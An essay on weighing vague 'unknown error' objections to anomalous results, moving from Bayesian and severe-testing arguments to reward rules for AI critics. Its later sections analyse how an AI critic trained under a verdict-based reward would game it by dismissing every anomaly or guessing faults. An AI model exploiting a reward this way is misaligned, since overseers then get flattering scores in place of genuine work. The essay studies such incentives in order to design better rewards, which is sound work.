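Another critic says that there was some error. To calculate a likelihood for this claim, the judge has to invent a distribution for the error, and spreads it evenly from −1000 to +1000 ns. The density is then 1/2000, or 0.0005 per ns. The density under the cable explanation is 0.0265, so the data are about 53 times as likely under that explanation. Even if the judge initially thought an unidentified error was 20 times as probable as a fault in this particular cable, the cable fault is now 2.65 times as probable as the unidentified error.

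The claimant might propose "some unknown new effect", which is just as vague and gets the same 0.0005. Suppose the judge starts with relative odds of 20 for an unidentified error, 1 for the cable and 2 for an unidentified new effect.

| Explanation | Probability before | Density at 60 ns | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some other, unidentified error | 87% | 0.0005 | 27% |
| The cable | 4% | 0.0265 | 71% |
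| Some unidentified new effect | 9% | 0.0005 | 3% |

The unidentified error was ten times as probable as the new effect both before and after the measurement, so a debate between a claimant and a critic who both stay vague would leave the judge's odds unchanged. The new effect became less probable only because the cable explanation became more probable. A claimant whose theory had predicted 58 ns in advance would have gained in the same way as the critic who proposed the cable.

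The critic with the cable also took a risk. If she had measured 110 ns, the density at 60 would have been about 0.00005, and the data would have favoured the catch-all by 9 to 1. She also did not choose her figure to fit the 60 ns. A critic who measures nothing, and could equally well have blamed any delay in the range, cannot claim a density of 0.0265 by choosing 65 ns after the fact. His density has to be averaged over all the delays he might have chosen, which makes it 0.0005 again.

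The weak point of the calculation is the range of ±1000 ns, which the judge made up. With a range of ±100 ns the cable's advantage falls to about 5 to 1, too little to overcome the 20 to 1 prior, and with ±10,000 ns it rises to 530 to 1. But there is a limit to how much a favourable choice can help the catch-all. An unspecified error has no direction, so it seems fair to centre its curve on zero. Of all the bell curves centred on zero, the one with a width of 60 ns gives the highest density at 60, about 0.004. Even with the curve fitted to the answer in this way, the cable would still be ahead by 6.6 to 1. A critic who wants a better likelihood for an unknown error can commit to a narrow range before seeing the anomaly, but he loses if the anomaly falls outside it.

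### Dividing the blame

Some philosophers have hoped that Bayes' rule would solve Duhem's problem outright by showing how much a failed prediction should count against the theory and how much against the auxiliary assumptions. Jon Dorling gave the standard example in 1979. In the nineteenth century the Moon seemed to be speeding up by more than Newtonian calculations allowed. The calculations assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter, and astronomers eventually gave up that assumption and kept Newton's theory.

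Dorling gave the theory $H$ a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption $A$ a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both were true, the anomaly $e'$ could not occur. If the theory was false but the assumption true, $e'$ had a very small probability, because nobody had a plausible rival theory that predicted it. If the assumption was false, $e'$ was 50 times as probable as that. Mayo calculates that observing $e'$ lowers the probability of the theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

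The result depends mostly on the factor of 50. If we keep Dorling's priors and change only that factor, we reach quite different conclusions.

| How many times as probable the anomaly is if the assumption is false | Theory, after | Assumption, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.600 |

In the last row, the assumption loses no probability and only the theory becomes less probable. Dorling could defend a high factor because he had a named explanation. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which makes the Moon appear to speed up, and physicists could ask how large the effect should be. A critic who says only that some assumption is false has no such argument for choosing a factor of 50 rather than 0.1.

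Michael Strevens tried in 2001 to do without the factor. He treated the anomaly as if the only thing it revealed were that the theory and the assumption are not both true. For independent $H$ and $A$ this gives

$$P(H\mid \text{not both})=\frac{P(H)\,[1-P(A)]}{1-P(H)\,P(A)},$$

which with Dorling's priors is 0.36/0.46, or 0.783, the same as the middle row. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is far stronger than it looks. An astronomer who measures the Moon's acceleration learns a particular value, which may fit one explanation much better than another, and Strevens's formula ignores it. The formula does seem to suit the catch-all explanation, which has nothing to say about the particular value either. It even gives the critic some support, since the theory starts out stronger and so keeps more of its probability. But that support comes entirely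 from the priors, and the judge had those already.

### Doing without priors

Other philosophers object more to the priors than to the likelihoods. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, doubts that Newton's theory has an objective probability given that there are seven planets. He argues that if the priors are only someone's opinions, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame one assumption over another. He prefers to use likelihoods alone.

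In Sober's example, a man named Newman takes a tuberculosis test. The hypothesis is that he has the disease, and the auxiliary assumption is that the test kit came from a company in Madison, though it may have come from one in Middleton. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without. The Madison kit gave a positive result for 997 of the sick and 2 of the healthy, and the Middleton kit for 990 of the sick and 5 of the healthy.

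Newman tests positive for tuberculosis. The result favours his having the disease by 997 to 2 if the test kit is from Madison and by 990 to 5 if it is from Middleton, so either way it is strong evidence that he is ill. But it is very weak evidence about where the kit came from. If he is ill, it favours Madison by only 997 to 990, and if he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. Sober takes this as a counterexample to the view, associated with Duhem and Quine, that evidence must bear on a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions in the same way.

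The example works because all four combinations of patient and kit give a definite probability to a positive result. If the alternative to a Madison kit were "there is something wrong with the kit", two of the four probabilities would be missing, because a faulty kit might give a positive result for everyone, for nobody, or at random. So avoiding priors doesn't rescue the catch-all explanation. It arguably makes things worse, because the catch-all has a prior but no likelihood.

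### Testing the suspected error separately

Mayo thinks neither the priors nor the search for a likelihood matters. She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, in which one chooses numbers to produce the verdict scientists actually reached. Swapping the numbers for $H$ and $A$ would justify the opposite verdict equally well. In her view, a scientist who blames an auxiliary assumption needs evidence about that assumption, and confidence in the main theory is irrelevant.

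Mayo asks for evidence from a severe test. A hypothesis passes one if the result agrees with it and such good agreement would have been very unlikely had the hypothesis been false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must judge from the symptoms of the whole body, not a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. A doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other disease that causes a sore throat or estimating how probable each one is.

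She illustrates this with the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory did, and the photographs favoured Einstein. Newton's defenders suggested other causes for the extra bending, such as air that cooled in the Moon's shadow and acted as a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a temperature drop nobody had observed, and that the lens would have been far too weak anyway. The physicist Oliver Lodge was deeply attached to the ether, the supposed medium for light, because he hoped to communicate through it with his dead son. On Dorling's scheme, a man with Lodge's beliefs could be practically certain that something other than gravity had bent the light, but Lodge's colleagues ignored his beliefs and examined the causes he proposed.

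One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton. Arthur Eddington and others discounted it because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They had evidence for this in the observers' notes, which recorded a serious change of focus. To measure the bending, they needed to know the change in focus between the eclipse plates and the comparison plates to within 0.03 mm, and they did not know it that precisely for these plates. This was a good reason to set the plates aside, but it did not show that a warm mirror would produce Newton's value in particular.

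"Some unknown error" cannot pass a severe test, because the probability that the findings will agree with it is 100 percent even if it is false. The cable explanation faces a much more severe test. If the cable's delay had nothing to do with the anomaly and could have been anything within ±1000 ns, it had a 1 in 200 chance of falling within 5 ns of the value needed to explain the anomaly. Repairing the cable and checking whether the anomaly disappears would be an even more severe test.

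Mayo also warns about searching the data for an explanation. A researcher who expects a chemical to cause cancer and finds no excess cases can look through the data until he finds something, such as a higher intake of vitamins, that might have cancelled out the effect. Each comparison may be sound, but the search as a whole had a high chance of finding something. Similarly, a critic who measures 200 components, each with a 1 in 200 chance of matching the anomaly by luck, has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one lucky match. A judge who sees only the match would badly overrate it, so critics should have to report how many components they checked.

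Mayo admits that scientists do not always have a warranted way of assigning blame. When they do not, her approach leaves the question open. This may be right for a laboratory that can run more tests, but it is less helpful to someone who must decide now whether to fund a follow-up experiment. That person needs to know how often hidden errors occur, even if nobody can find the specific error.

### How often hidden errors occur

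Physicists have long known that hidden errors are common. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden remarked that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times their estimated errors. He thought those estimates had little to do with the real errors.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, better ones. One measure they used was the surprise index, the share of results that are wrong by more than 2.3 times the stated standard deviation. If errors followed a bell curve and physicists judged their uncertainties correctly, the index would be about 2 percent. Physicists consistently underestimated their errors. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this with the overconfidence found in psychology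 experiments that ask people to estimate quantities, where the surprise index is typically between 20 and 45 percent. Their method has to treat the later value as the truth, and it covers only constants important enough to keep measuring.

The history of speed-of-light measurements supports the catch-all explanation. Early in the twentieth century, the measured values differed enough for one scientist to propose that light was slowing down and another that its speed rose and fell in a regular cycle. A critic who answered "unknown error" would have been right. Measurements made between 1935 and 1941 agreed well with one another, but they were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. The same critic might have been reassured by that agreement and dropped the objection when it still applied.

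Bailey's survey is much larger. He chose quantities with at least five published measurements and compared every pair, dividing the difference between the two values by their combined uncertainty. Disagreements of more than 5 sigma made up 2.0 percent of the comparisons in medicine, 3.3 percent in nuclear physics and 7.8 percent for seven fundamental constants, so they don't seem to be rarer for important quantities. The rate was 12 percent in the comparisons between laboratories, where participants did not know what value to expect or what the others had found.

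Very large disagreements were also more common than a bell curve predicts. Under a bell curve, a difference of more than 10 sigma is about $4\times10^{16}$ times as rare as one of more than 5 sigma, but in the nuclear data it was less than four times as rare. Reporting 10 sigma instead of 5 therefore does much less to rule out a hidden error than it would under a bell curve.

This provides a rough likelihood for the catch-all after all. The timing anomaly of 60 ± 10 ns is a 6-sigma disagreement. If the measurement is typical of particle physics, the curve that Bailey fitted to those data implies a density of about 0.0003 per ns for a discrepancy of that size without any new effect. A bell curve would give $6\times10^{-10}$. Suppose a physicist gives an unspecified new effect one chance in a thousand and spreads its size evenly over ±1000 ns. With the bell curve, she would conclude that the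 new effect is about 800 times as probable as its absence. With Bailey's curve, the odds are nearly 600 to 1 the other way. (The curve describes disagreements between two measurements, so applying it to a measurement and a theory is only an approximation.)

Hyman could have used figures like these to defend his refusal to believe, but they have limits. A disagreement between two measurements does not show which is wrong, or why. Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations hide some of the errors. The rates also vary a great deal. Six experienced national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements when comparing physical standards such as length and mass, but not when measuring, for example, the mercury in salmon. A judge would therefore need a rate for the kind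 of experiment in question.

### Building doubt into the calculation

Astronomers can include undiscovered errors in their calculations, but to do so they must say more about those errors than the critic with the catch-all does. Their main example is the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). Different teams' estimates have differed for decades by more than their stated uncertainties.

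Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, assumes that each measurement is either good or bad. A good one scatters around the true value according to its stated uncertainty. A bad one scatters much more widely, with a width $S$ that the analyst has to state. If $p$ is the probability that a measurement is good, and $G_i$ and $B_i$ are the densities of the $i$-th measurement in the two cases, then the probability of a value $H_0$ given the data $D$ is

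$$P(H_0\mid D)\propto P(H_0)\int_0^1 P(p)\prod_{i}\big[\,p\,G_i+(1-p)\,B_i\,\big]\,dp.$$

The integral averages over all possible values of $p$, because nobody knows how reliable the field is. Agreement among the measurements raises the estimate of $p$, and disagreement lowers it.

Suppose three bathroom scales give a man's weight as 180, 181 and 190 pounds, each supposedly accurate to 1 pound. The ordinary average is 183.7, which doesn't fit any of the readings. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each scale has a 75 percent chance of being good and that bad ones are off by about 10 pounds. The probability that the third scale is bad is then about 97 percent. This calculation identifies which scale is probably bad without identifying what is wrong with it, which is more than a critic does by saying "there is an error somewhere". With only the first and third scales, the calculation could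 not have shown which one was more likely to be bad.

Press applied the method to 13 published values of the Hubble constant, with $S$ set to 30. It gave a 95 percent range of 66 to 82 and a 0.3 percent probability that all 13 measurements were bad. Most of the measurements had about a 75 percent chance of being good. *Median Statistics, H_0, and the Accelerating Universe* takes the median of the same 13 values, ignoring their stated uncertainties, and gets 73, close to the middle of Press's range. Press points out that a team with a wrong value cannot dominate the result by claiming a tiny uncertainty, because its measurement then looks bad. The team can still dominate the result by publishing the same mistake repeatedly, because the method treats measurements as independent.

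*Conservative cosmology* (Bernal and Peacock, 2018) is more pessimistic. In its model, every experiment may have shifted its result by an unknown amount. The shifts come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the analyst has to estimate its width from how well the experiments agree. The model also allows for experiments that misjudged their random errors, but a team can usually detect that from its own data. Bernal and Peacock are reluctant to put any upper limit on the shifts, and call their attitude "guilty until proved innocent".

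They conclude that "a single experiment gives no information whatsoever". If an error may be of any size, one result is compatible with every true value. Two results are not enough either, because the curve for the true value then has such heavy tails that its total probability is infinite. At least three independent experiments are necessary. A critic who will not limit the size of the unknown error can likewise dismiss any single anomalous experiment, but to be consistent he would also have to dismiss any single experiment that supports the accepted theory.

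With more experiments, allowing for an unspecified error adds only modest uncertainty if the results agree. When $N$ experiments agree, each with uncertainty $\sigma$, the central part of the result has a width of $\sigma/\sqrt{N-1}$ instead of the usual $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The increase is larger when they disagree. The ordinary way of combining five conflicting values of the Hubble constant gives $68.7 \pm 0.6$, while Bernal and Peacock's method gives $69.4^{+2.1}_{-1.4}$. They also combined a larger set of measurements of the nearby universe and found that the conflict with the value inferred from the early universe disappeared. They could not tell which experiments were at fault, and they say the calculation does not replace looking for errors in each experiment. *Bayesian 'Hyper-Parameters' Approach to Joint Estimation*, which describes a related method, likewise treats a low weight for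 an experiment as a reason to look for systematic effects rather than as proof that the experiment is bad.

*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compared the two models. Both usually made the central uncertainty about twice as large, and they made extreme values many orders of magnitude more probable. One case combined three tests of how readily light turns into matter. The ordinary calculation put the rate about 7 percent below the accepted theory's prediction, with a 90 percent range that excluded the predicted value. The discrepancy vanished under either model. But with Press's model, the 90 percent range ran from about a quarter of the predicted rate to nearly five times that rate, so the analysis could have missed a real departure from the theory.

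Hatfield also simulated sabotage by generating 100 sets of four measurements and replacing one measurement in each set with a random value. The ordinary method came close to the true value 40 percent of the time, Bernal and Peacock's 41 percent and Press's 90 percent. Hatfield notes that this comparison favours Press, because Press's model assumes exactly this kind of failure. Bernal and Peacock's model did give suitably larger uncertainties. Neither model can identify the cause of an error, and both require the analyst to decide what sort of error to expect.

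### Taking a critic's word for it

A judge who has read Bailey may already believe that an unknown error produced most 6-sigma anomalies. To decide whether a critic's saying so should make her more confident, she can treat his statement as evidence and ask how much more often he makes it about anomalies with mundane causes than about real effects.

In the earlier example of 90 mundane anomalies and 10 real effects, the critic who always says "unknown error" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds that an anomaly is mundane stay at 9 to 1. The critic who investigated dismissed 78 of the 90 mundane anomalies and only 2 of the 10 real effects. His dismissals have a likelihood ratio of (78/90)/(2/10), or about 4.3, so each one raises those odds to 39 to 1, even if he writes only "unknown error" in his report.

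So an unspecified doubt can be informative when the critic doubts selectively. The judge learns this from his record, which must include enough real effects to show that he sometimes accepts them. She could then reward him for accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives him the highest expected reward for reporting what he believes. She would have no reason to reward him for an explanation, because he has not given one, and the experimenters would still not know which cable to check.

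## What different reward rules would lead a critic to say

A critic's best reply to a reward rule is the answer that earns the most reward on average, given what the critic believes. Training tends to push an AI critic towards that reply, even if the judge hasn't worked out what it is. The rules and reward amounts below are illustrative. Most of the calculations reuse the 100 claimed anomalies, of which 90 are mundane and 10 are real effects.

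### Rule 1: pay for the verdict

Under the verdict rule, the judge gives the critic one unit of reward for each claim it dismisses that the judge later finds to be mundane. A critic that always answers "unknown error" still receives 90 units per 100 anomalies, because 90 of them are mundane.

Investigating cannot earn the critic more than dismissing every anomaly. If the critic thinks an anomaly has probability $m$ of being mundane, dismissing it earns $m$ on average and passing it earns nothing, so dismissing is the best choice however small $m$ is. Even a critic that knew the truth about every anomaly could earn no more than 90. If each investigation reduces the reward by 0.1, a critic that investigated all 100 would earn at most 80.

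Rewarding correct verdicts in both directions does not solve this. To maximize its reward, the critic should pass an anomaly only if it thinks a real effect is more likely than not. The careful critic described earlier passed 20 anomalies that each had only a 40 percent chance of being real, so under this rule it should have rejected them.

The judge could also penalize the critic for dismissing a real effect. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a similar reward for critics of scientific answers, with the largest bonus for criticism that turns a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for criticism that does the reverse. With a penalty of $f$, a critic that dismisses everything gets an average of $0.9-0.1f$ per anomaly, which is positive whenever $f$ is below 9. A penalty above 9 would make the critic selective, but the critic could still write "unknown error" under every dismissal.

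### Rule 2: pay for a signature

Under the signature rule, the critic must name an explanation and predict a signature, which someone looks for in data the critic has not seen. The judge gives the critic a reward of 1 if the signature appears, $-c$ if it does not, and 0 if the critic stays silent. A catch-all explanation has no signature, so it earns no more than silence.

If the critic thinks the signature will appear with probability $p$, speaking earns on average

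$$p-c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p>c/(1+c)$. With a charge of 1, the critic should speak only if it expects to succeed more than half the time. With a charge of 1/4, a 20 percent chance is enough.

Examiners have long used this rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) recommends the rule for testing language models, and shows that a penalty of $L$ for errors creates the same incentive as a reward of $L/(1+L)$ for declining to answer.

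Without the charge, a critic loses nothing by guessing wrong. Suppose it submits twenty independent guesses, each with a 5 percent chance of success. It then has a 64 percent chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of at least one success, which with no charge would make it look like a competent investigator. With a charge of 1/4, the twenty guesses lose 3.75 units on average, and with a charge of 1 they lose 18.

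With a low charge, critics report more hunches, but more of them fail, and each failure takes someone's time. It seems sensible to set $c$ near the loss from a failed test divided by the net benefit of finding a fault. If a failed test wastes a day and finding the fault saves a net four days, a charge of 1/4 is about right.

All this assumes that the critic knows its chance of success and acts on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the same rule on a different scale and notes that the incentive does not give a model that knowledge. Telling a model the rule may not be enough either. Kalai and colleagues stated the penalties to four frontier models, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models that could reply "I abstain". Raising the stated threshold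 from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they did so by less than one percentage point.

### Why testability alone is not enough

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a simpler rule fails, one that pays the critic for any explanation that could be refuted and fines the critic if it is. In the paper's example, an expert claims to know what is in an urn whose balls could be any of $n$ colours, and must declare at least one colour impossible. He receives $u$, but pays a fine of $d$ if someone then draws a ball of a colour he ruled out.

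Suppose there are 20 colours, the payment is 1 and the fine is 10. An expert who has never seen the urn can choose a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, he is wrong one time in twenty, so he earns $1-10/20=0.5$ on average. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant expert can also profit on average when the tester has unlimited data and the fine is as large as she likes. He chooses at random among theories that someone could refute but probably never will.

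The signature rule avoids this problem because the critic has to predict something that will happen. An ignorant critic naming the colour of the next ball is right only one time in twenty, so with a charge of 1 it loses 0.9 per guess on average.

But the signature rule also keeps some well-informed critics silent. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if a contract pays for confirmed predictions, and an informed expert would accept it whatever the truth turned out to be, an ignorant expert would accept it too. A judge who wants to keep out ignorant experts therefore has to turn away some informed ones as well. For example, someone who knows that the urn holds equal numbers of all twenty colours should stay silent under this rule, despite knowing everything there is to know about the urn.

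The critic that is 95 percent sure of an error but has ten equally likely suspects is in the same position. Each suspect has a 9.5 percent chance of being at fault, so the critic should stay silent unless the charge is below about 0.105. If it investigates and clears eight of the ten, each of the other two has about a 40 percent chance, which is enough to speak at a charge of 1/4 but not at 1.

### What makes a signature worth paying for

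A critic can also satisfy the signature rule with a prediction that would come true even if the critic's explanation were wrong. Suppose it blames a worn spring for an odd reading on the bathroom scale and predicts that a heavier man will get a higher reading. *ULTRADISCOVERY* requires each account its agent considers to come with a next step and an expected result, such that a different result would refute the account. The agent drops an account after two refutations. Requiring an expected result excludes the catch-all, but the prediction about the heavier man would still meet the requirement.

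Weighing the heavier man is not a severe test in Mayo's sense, because he would get a higher reading whether or not the spring was worn.

A judge can measure how informative a signature is in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. If a signature appears 90 percent of the time when the named error is present and 5 percent of the time otherwise, then seeing it multiplies the odds of that error by 18. That is worth

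$$\log_2\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx 4.2\text{ bits}.$$

If the signature does not appear, the odds fall by a factor of 9.5, or about 3.2 bits.

| Chance of the signature if the error is present | Chance otherwise | Bits if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 45% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 7.6 |

A flat reward of 1 for each signature that appears works badly for this table. With a charge of 1/4 for each signature offered, a critic with no information would still offer the ones in the top two rows, because they appear at least 45 percent of the time anyway. But no critic would offer the one in the bottom row, which is the most informative, because even a critic that is certain of its explanation has only a 20 percent chance of success.

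The chance that the signature appears anyway is therefore very important. Neither party can be trusted to estimate it, because the critic wants a low figure and the claimant wants a high one. Someone can often measure it by looking for the signature in data with no anomaly. If it appears in 5 of 100 runs with no anomaly, the chance is about 5 percent.

### Rule 3: pay for a forecast

The forecast rule lets critics earn a reward for a doubt they cannot explain. The judge asks for the probability $r$ that the anomaly will survive replication, then rewards the critic according to the replication result.

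*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that rewarding a critic with the probability it gave to the actual outcome encourages lying. If the critic believes an anomaly has a 30 percent chance of surviving but reports a probability of $r$, its average reward is $0.3r+0.7(1-r)$. This is highest at $r=0$, so the critic does best by claiming to be certain that the anomaly won't survive.

A proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the best score on average, avoids this. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the two best-known examples to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. Brier's rule penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and Good's gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome.

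To avoid paying for common knowledge, the judge can measure Brier's score against the score of someone who always forecasts the usual survival rate $b$. Here $b$ is 0.1, since 90 percent of anomalies are mundane. Let $y$ be 1 if the anomaly survives and 0 if it does not. The payment is

$$(y-b)^2-(y-r)^2.$$

The critic's forecast cannot change the first term, so the rule is still proper. A critic whose true probability is $q$ earns on average

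$$(q-b)^2-(q-r)^2,$$

which is highest when $r=q$. An honest critic therefore earns $(q-b)^2$, so it profits only if its belief differs from the usual rate.

A critic that gives every anomaly a 10 percent chance of being real earns zero on each. One that has no information but declares every anomaly certain to vanish gains 0.01 on each of the 90 mundane ones and loses 0.19 on each of the 10 real ones, for a total of −1. The careful critic can forecast 2.5 percent for the 80 anomalies it dismisses, of which 2 are real, and 40 percent for the 20 it passes. It earns 0.45 on the first group and 1.8 on the second, for a total of 2.25. Most of its reward comes from identifying anomalies that are more likely than usual to be real, because when 90 percent are mundane, learning that one of them is mundane adds little information.

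The forecast rule is closely related to the signature rule. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold rules, in which it pays to act only above some probability $t$. For this payment, the connection is

$$(y-b)^2-(y-r)^2=2\int_b^r (y-t)\,dt.$$

The term $y-t$ is the profit on a bet that costs $t$ and pays 1 if the anomaly survives. A critic that forecasts 40 percent is in effect buying a small bet at every price from 10 to 40 percent, while one that forecasts 2 percent is selling a small bet at every price from 10 down to 2 percent. Under the signature rule, the critic can bet at only one price.

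### Making an investigation worth the trouble

A total of 2.25 units is not much for investigating 100 anomalies. If each investigation costs 0.05 units, the careful critic loses money and would do better to repeat the base rate. To raise the reward, the judge can multiply every payment by the same number, which *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes keeps a scoring rule proper, but her budget may be limited.

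In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) ask which proper scoring rule gives the strongest incentive to investigate when every score must lie within a fixed range. Their motivating example is students grading one another's work. A student who knows that the average mark is 0.8 can submit 0.8 without reading anything and still score fairly well. They find that under the best rule for a single quantity, the forecaster's expected score is V-shaped and is lowest when the forecast equals the average.

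In the anomaly example, the critic would say only whether a claim is more or less likely than usual to survive. "More likely" earns 1 if the claim survives, and "less likely" earns 1/9 if it does not. A critic with no information earns 0.1 on average whichever it says, or 10 per 100 anomalies. The careful critic earns 16.7. The extra 6.7 would cover its costs of 5, while the quadratic rule's 2.25 would not, but the judge would no longer learn how strong the critic's doubts are.

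The choice of rule can depend on the purpose. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as training rewards for language models. All five reward honesty, but they differ in which probabilities they emphasise. A judge who sees anomalies that nearly always vanish might therefore choose a rule sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

### Combining signatures and forecasts

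The table compares four critics under the three rules, before any costs of investigating. The signature rule has a charge of 1, and the forecast rule uses the quadratic payment.

| What the critic does with 100 anomalies | Verdict rule | Signature rule | Forecast rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "unknown error" and forecasts 10% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always names a fault at random, is right 5% of the time, and forecasts 10% | 90 | −90 | 0 |
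| Investigates and doubts selectively, but names no fault | 78 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Does the same, but names 30 faults, of which 24 show their signature | 78 | 18 | 2.25 |

The verdict rule ranks these critics in almost the reverse of the order a laboratory would prefer. A judge could add the signature and forecast rewards together. The critic that finds faults would then receive the most, and the critic that only judges accurately how much to doubt a result would receive less.

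A critic that is 98 percent sure an anomaly will vanish, when the usual figure is 90 percent, receives an average reward of only 0.0064 for that forecast. If the judge multiplies forecast rewards by 50, the average rises to 0.32, still well below the reward of 1 for a confirmed signature. But the critic then gains 0.48 when it is right and loses 7.5 when it is wrong, so a few unlucky cases could cancel the gains from many correct forecasts.

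The replication also has to use different equipment. Suppose a critic discovers the loose cable and knows that the claimant will repeat the experiment without fixing it. The critic could honestly forecast that the anomaly will survive, and be rewarded for the forecast without mentioning the cable. The reward for a confirmed signature should be large enough to make disclosure more attractive, but it is safer to have another laboratory do the replication.

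Applying the forecast rule to the signature itself would be neater. The critic states the probability $r$ that its signature will appear. The judge publishes a reference probability $s$ that the signature would appear anyway, and awards $\log_2(r/s)$ if it appears and $\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-s}$ if it does not. With $r$ at 90 percent and $s$ at 5 percent, the critic gains 4.2 if the signature appears and loses 3.2 if it does not. A critic that estimates only a 50 percent chance does best to report that, and earns 1.2 on average. The judge no longer has to choose a charge, and surprising signatures earn more than safe ones.

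Under this version's logarithmic rule, a critic that claims certainty and is wrong loses an infinite amount, so the judge would have to forbid extreme forecasts. The reward also depends heavily on $s$. If the signature appears 30 percent of the time without the error, but the judge has set $s$ at 5 percent, a critic that knows this can earn about 0.47 per anomaly without finding anything.

### Settling the test

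The judge, or someone with no stake in the answer, should decide whether the signature appeared, because the critic wants to find it and the claimant, who usually controls the apparatus, would prefer not to. Before anyone opens the fresh data, the judge can write down what will count as an appearance, who will look, and by when. Checking is easier for software companies that pay for reports of security flaws, because they can often just run the demonstration again.

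Settling an anomaly may take 23 days, as it did with Neptune, or decades. Training an AI critic requires many rewards, so waiting years for each one is impractical. One option is to train on old anomalies with known causes, but a model that has read about the trains at Geneva can recite the explanation without working it out. Another is to plant errors in real data, which gives quick and certain answers, but only about the kinds of error people think to plant.

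A quick but unreliable check can sometimes stand in for a slow one. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project to forecast whether published results would replicate, points out that a market cannot close until someone knows the outcome. The project tested surrogate scoring, which uses a proxy with known error rates. Suppose the quick check wrongly fails a fraction $e_1$ of anomalies that would survive a full replication, and wrongly passes a fraction $e_0$ of those that would not. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the scores the critic would earn for survival and non-survival, the judge pays

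$$\frac{(1-e_0)S_1-e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ after a pass,}\qquad \frac{(1-e_1)S_0-e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ after a fail.}$$

The check's mistakes cancel on average, so the critic's average reward is the same as it would be with a full replication. Individual rewards vary more, especially if the check is poor. The judge also needs to know the check's error rates, which is hard when the dispute is about errors nobody has identified.

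If no test is feasible, a critic gets no reward under the signature rule, even if it is right. The judge can record the prediction with its date and reward the critic if a test becomes possible later. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* proposes a way to reward honest peer reviewers when no outcome is available to score them against. For anomalies, any method that relies on critics' agreement seems risky, since critics that all give the catch-all explanation will agree perfectly. Rewarding only feasible tests will also lead critics to search where tests are quick and easy, such as the analysis code, and neglect a detector that would take a year to rebuild.

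### What happens to the claim

As in Hyman's case, a judge can decline to accept a claim without rewarding anyone for doubting it. She judges the claim by how probable a real effect is, and rewards the critic for what the critic added. If she merges these two decisions, she has to either reward every justified doubt or accept every claim that no critic can explain.

A critic can also earn its reward by explaining only part of a result. In the timing example, it may find a real fault, with its signature, that accounts for 20 of the 60 nanoseconds. The claimant still has to explain the other 40.

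Merging them is particularly harmful when there are many critics and any one of them can reject a claim. Suppose each critic wrongly rejects a sound claim 2 percent of the time. If twenty independent critics examine it, the chance that at least one rejects it is $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33 percent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that holds whether or not the critics are independent. With $m$ critics and a false-rejection rate of $\gamma$, the chance of losing a sound candidate is at most $m\gamma$, which is 40 percent in this example.

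Adding critics removes more bad claims, but each added critic removes fewer than the last. If each critic also has a 30 percent chance of catching a mundane anomaly, the results for the 100 anomalies are as follows.

| Independent critics, each with a veto | Real effects left, of 10 | Mundane anomalies left, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 63 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 15 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.1 |

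Going from ten critics to twenty removes another 2.5 mundane anomalies and 1.5 real effects, which is not worthwhile if real effects are rare and valuable. Sunkaraneni and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used AI critics to filter proposed software fixes. Their system solved 75.8 percent of the tasks with no filter, 76.4 percent when they discarded fixes that none of five critics approved, and 76.0 percent when all five had to approve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests having an independent critic check an answer once and giving the judge both the answer and the criticism, so the judge still decides.

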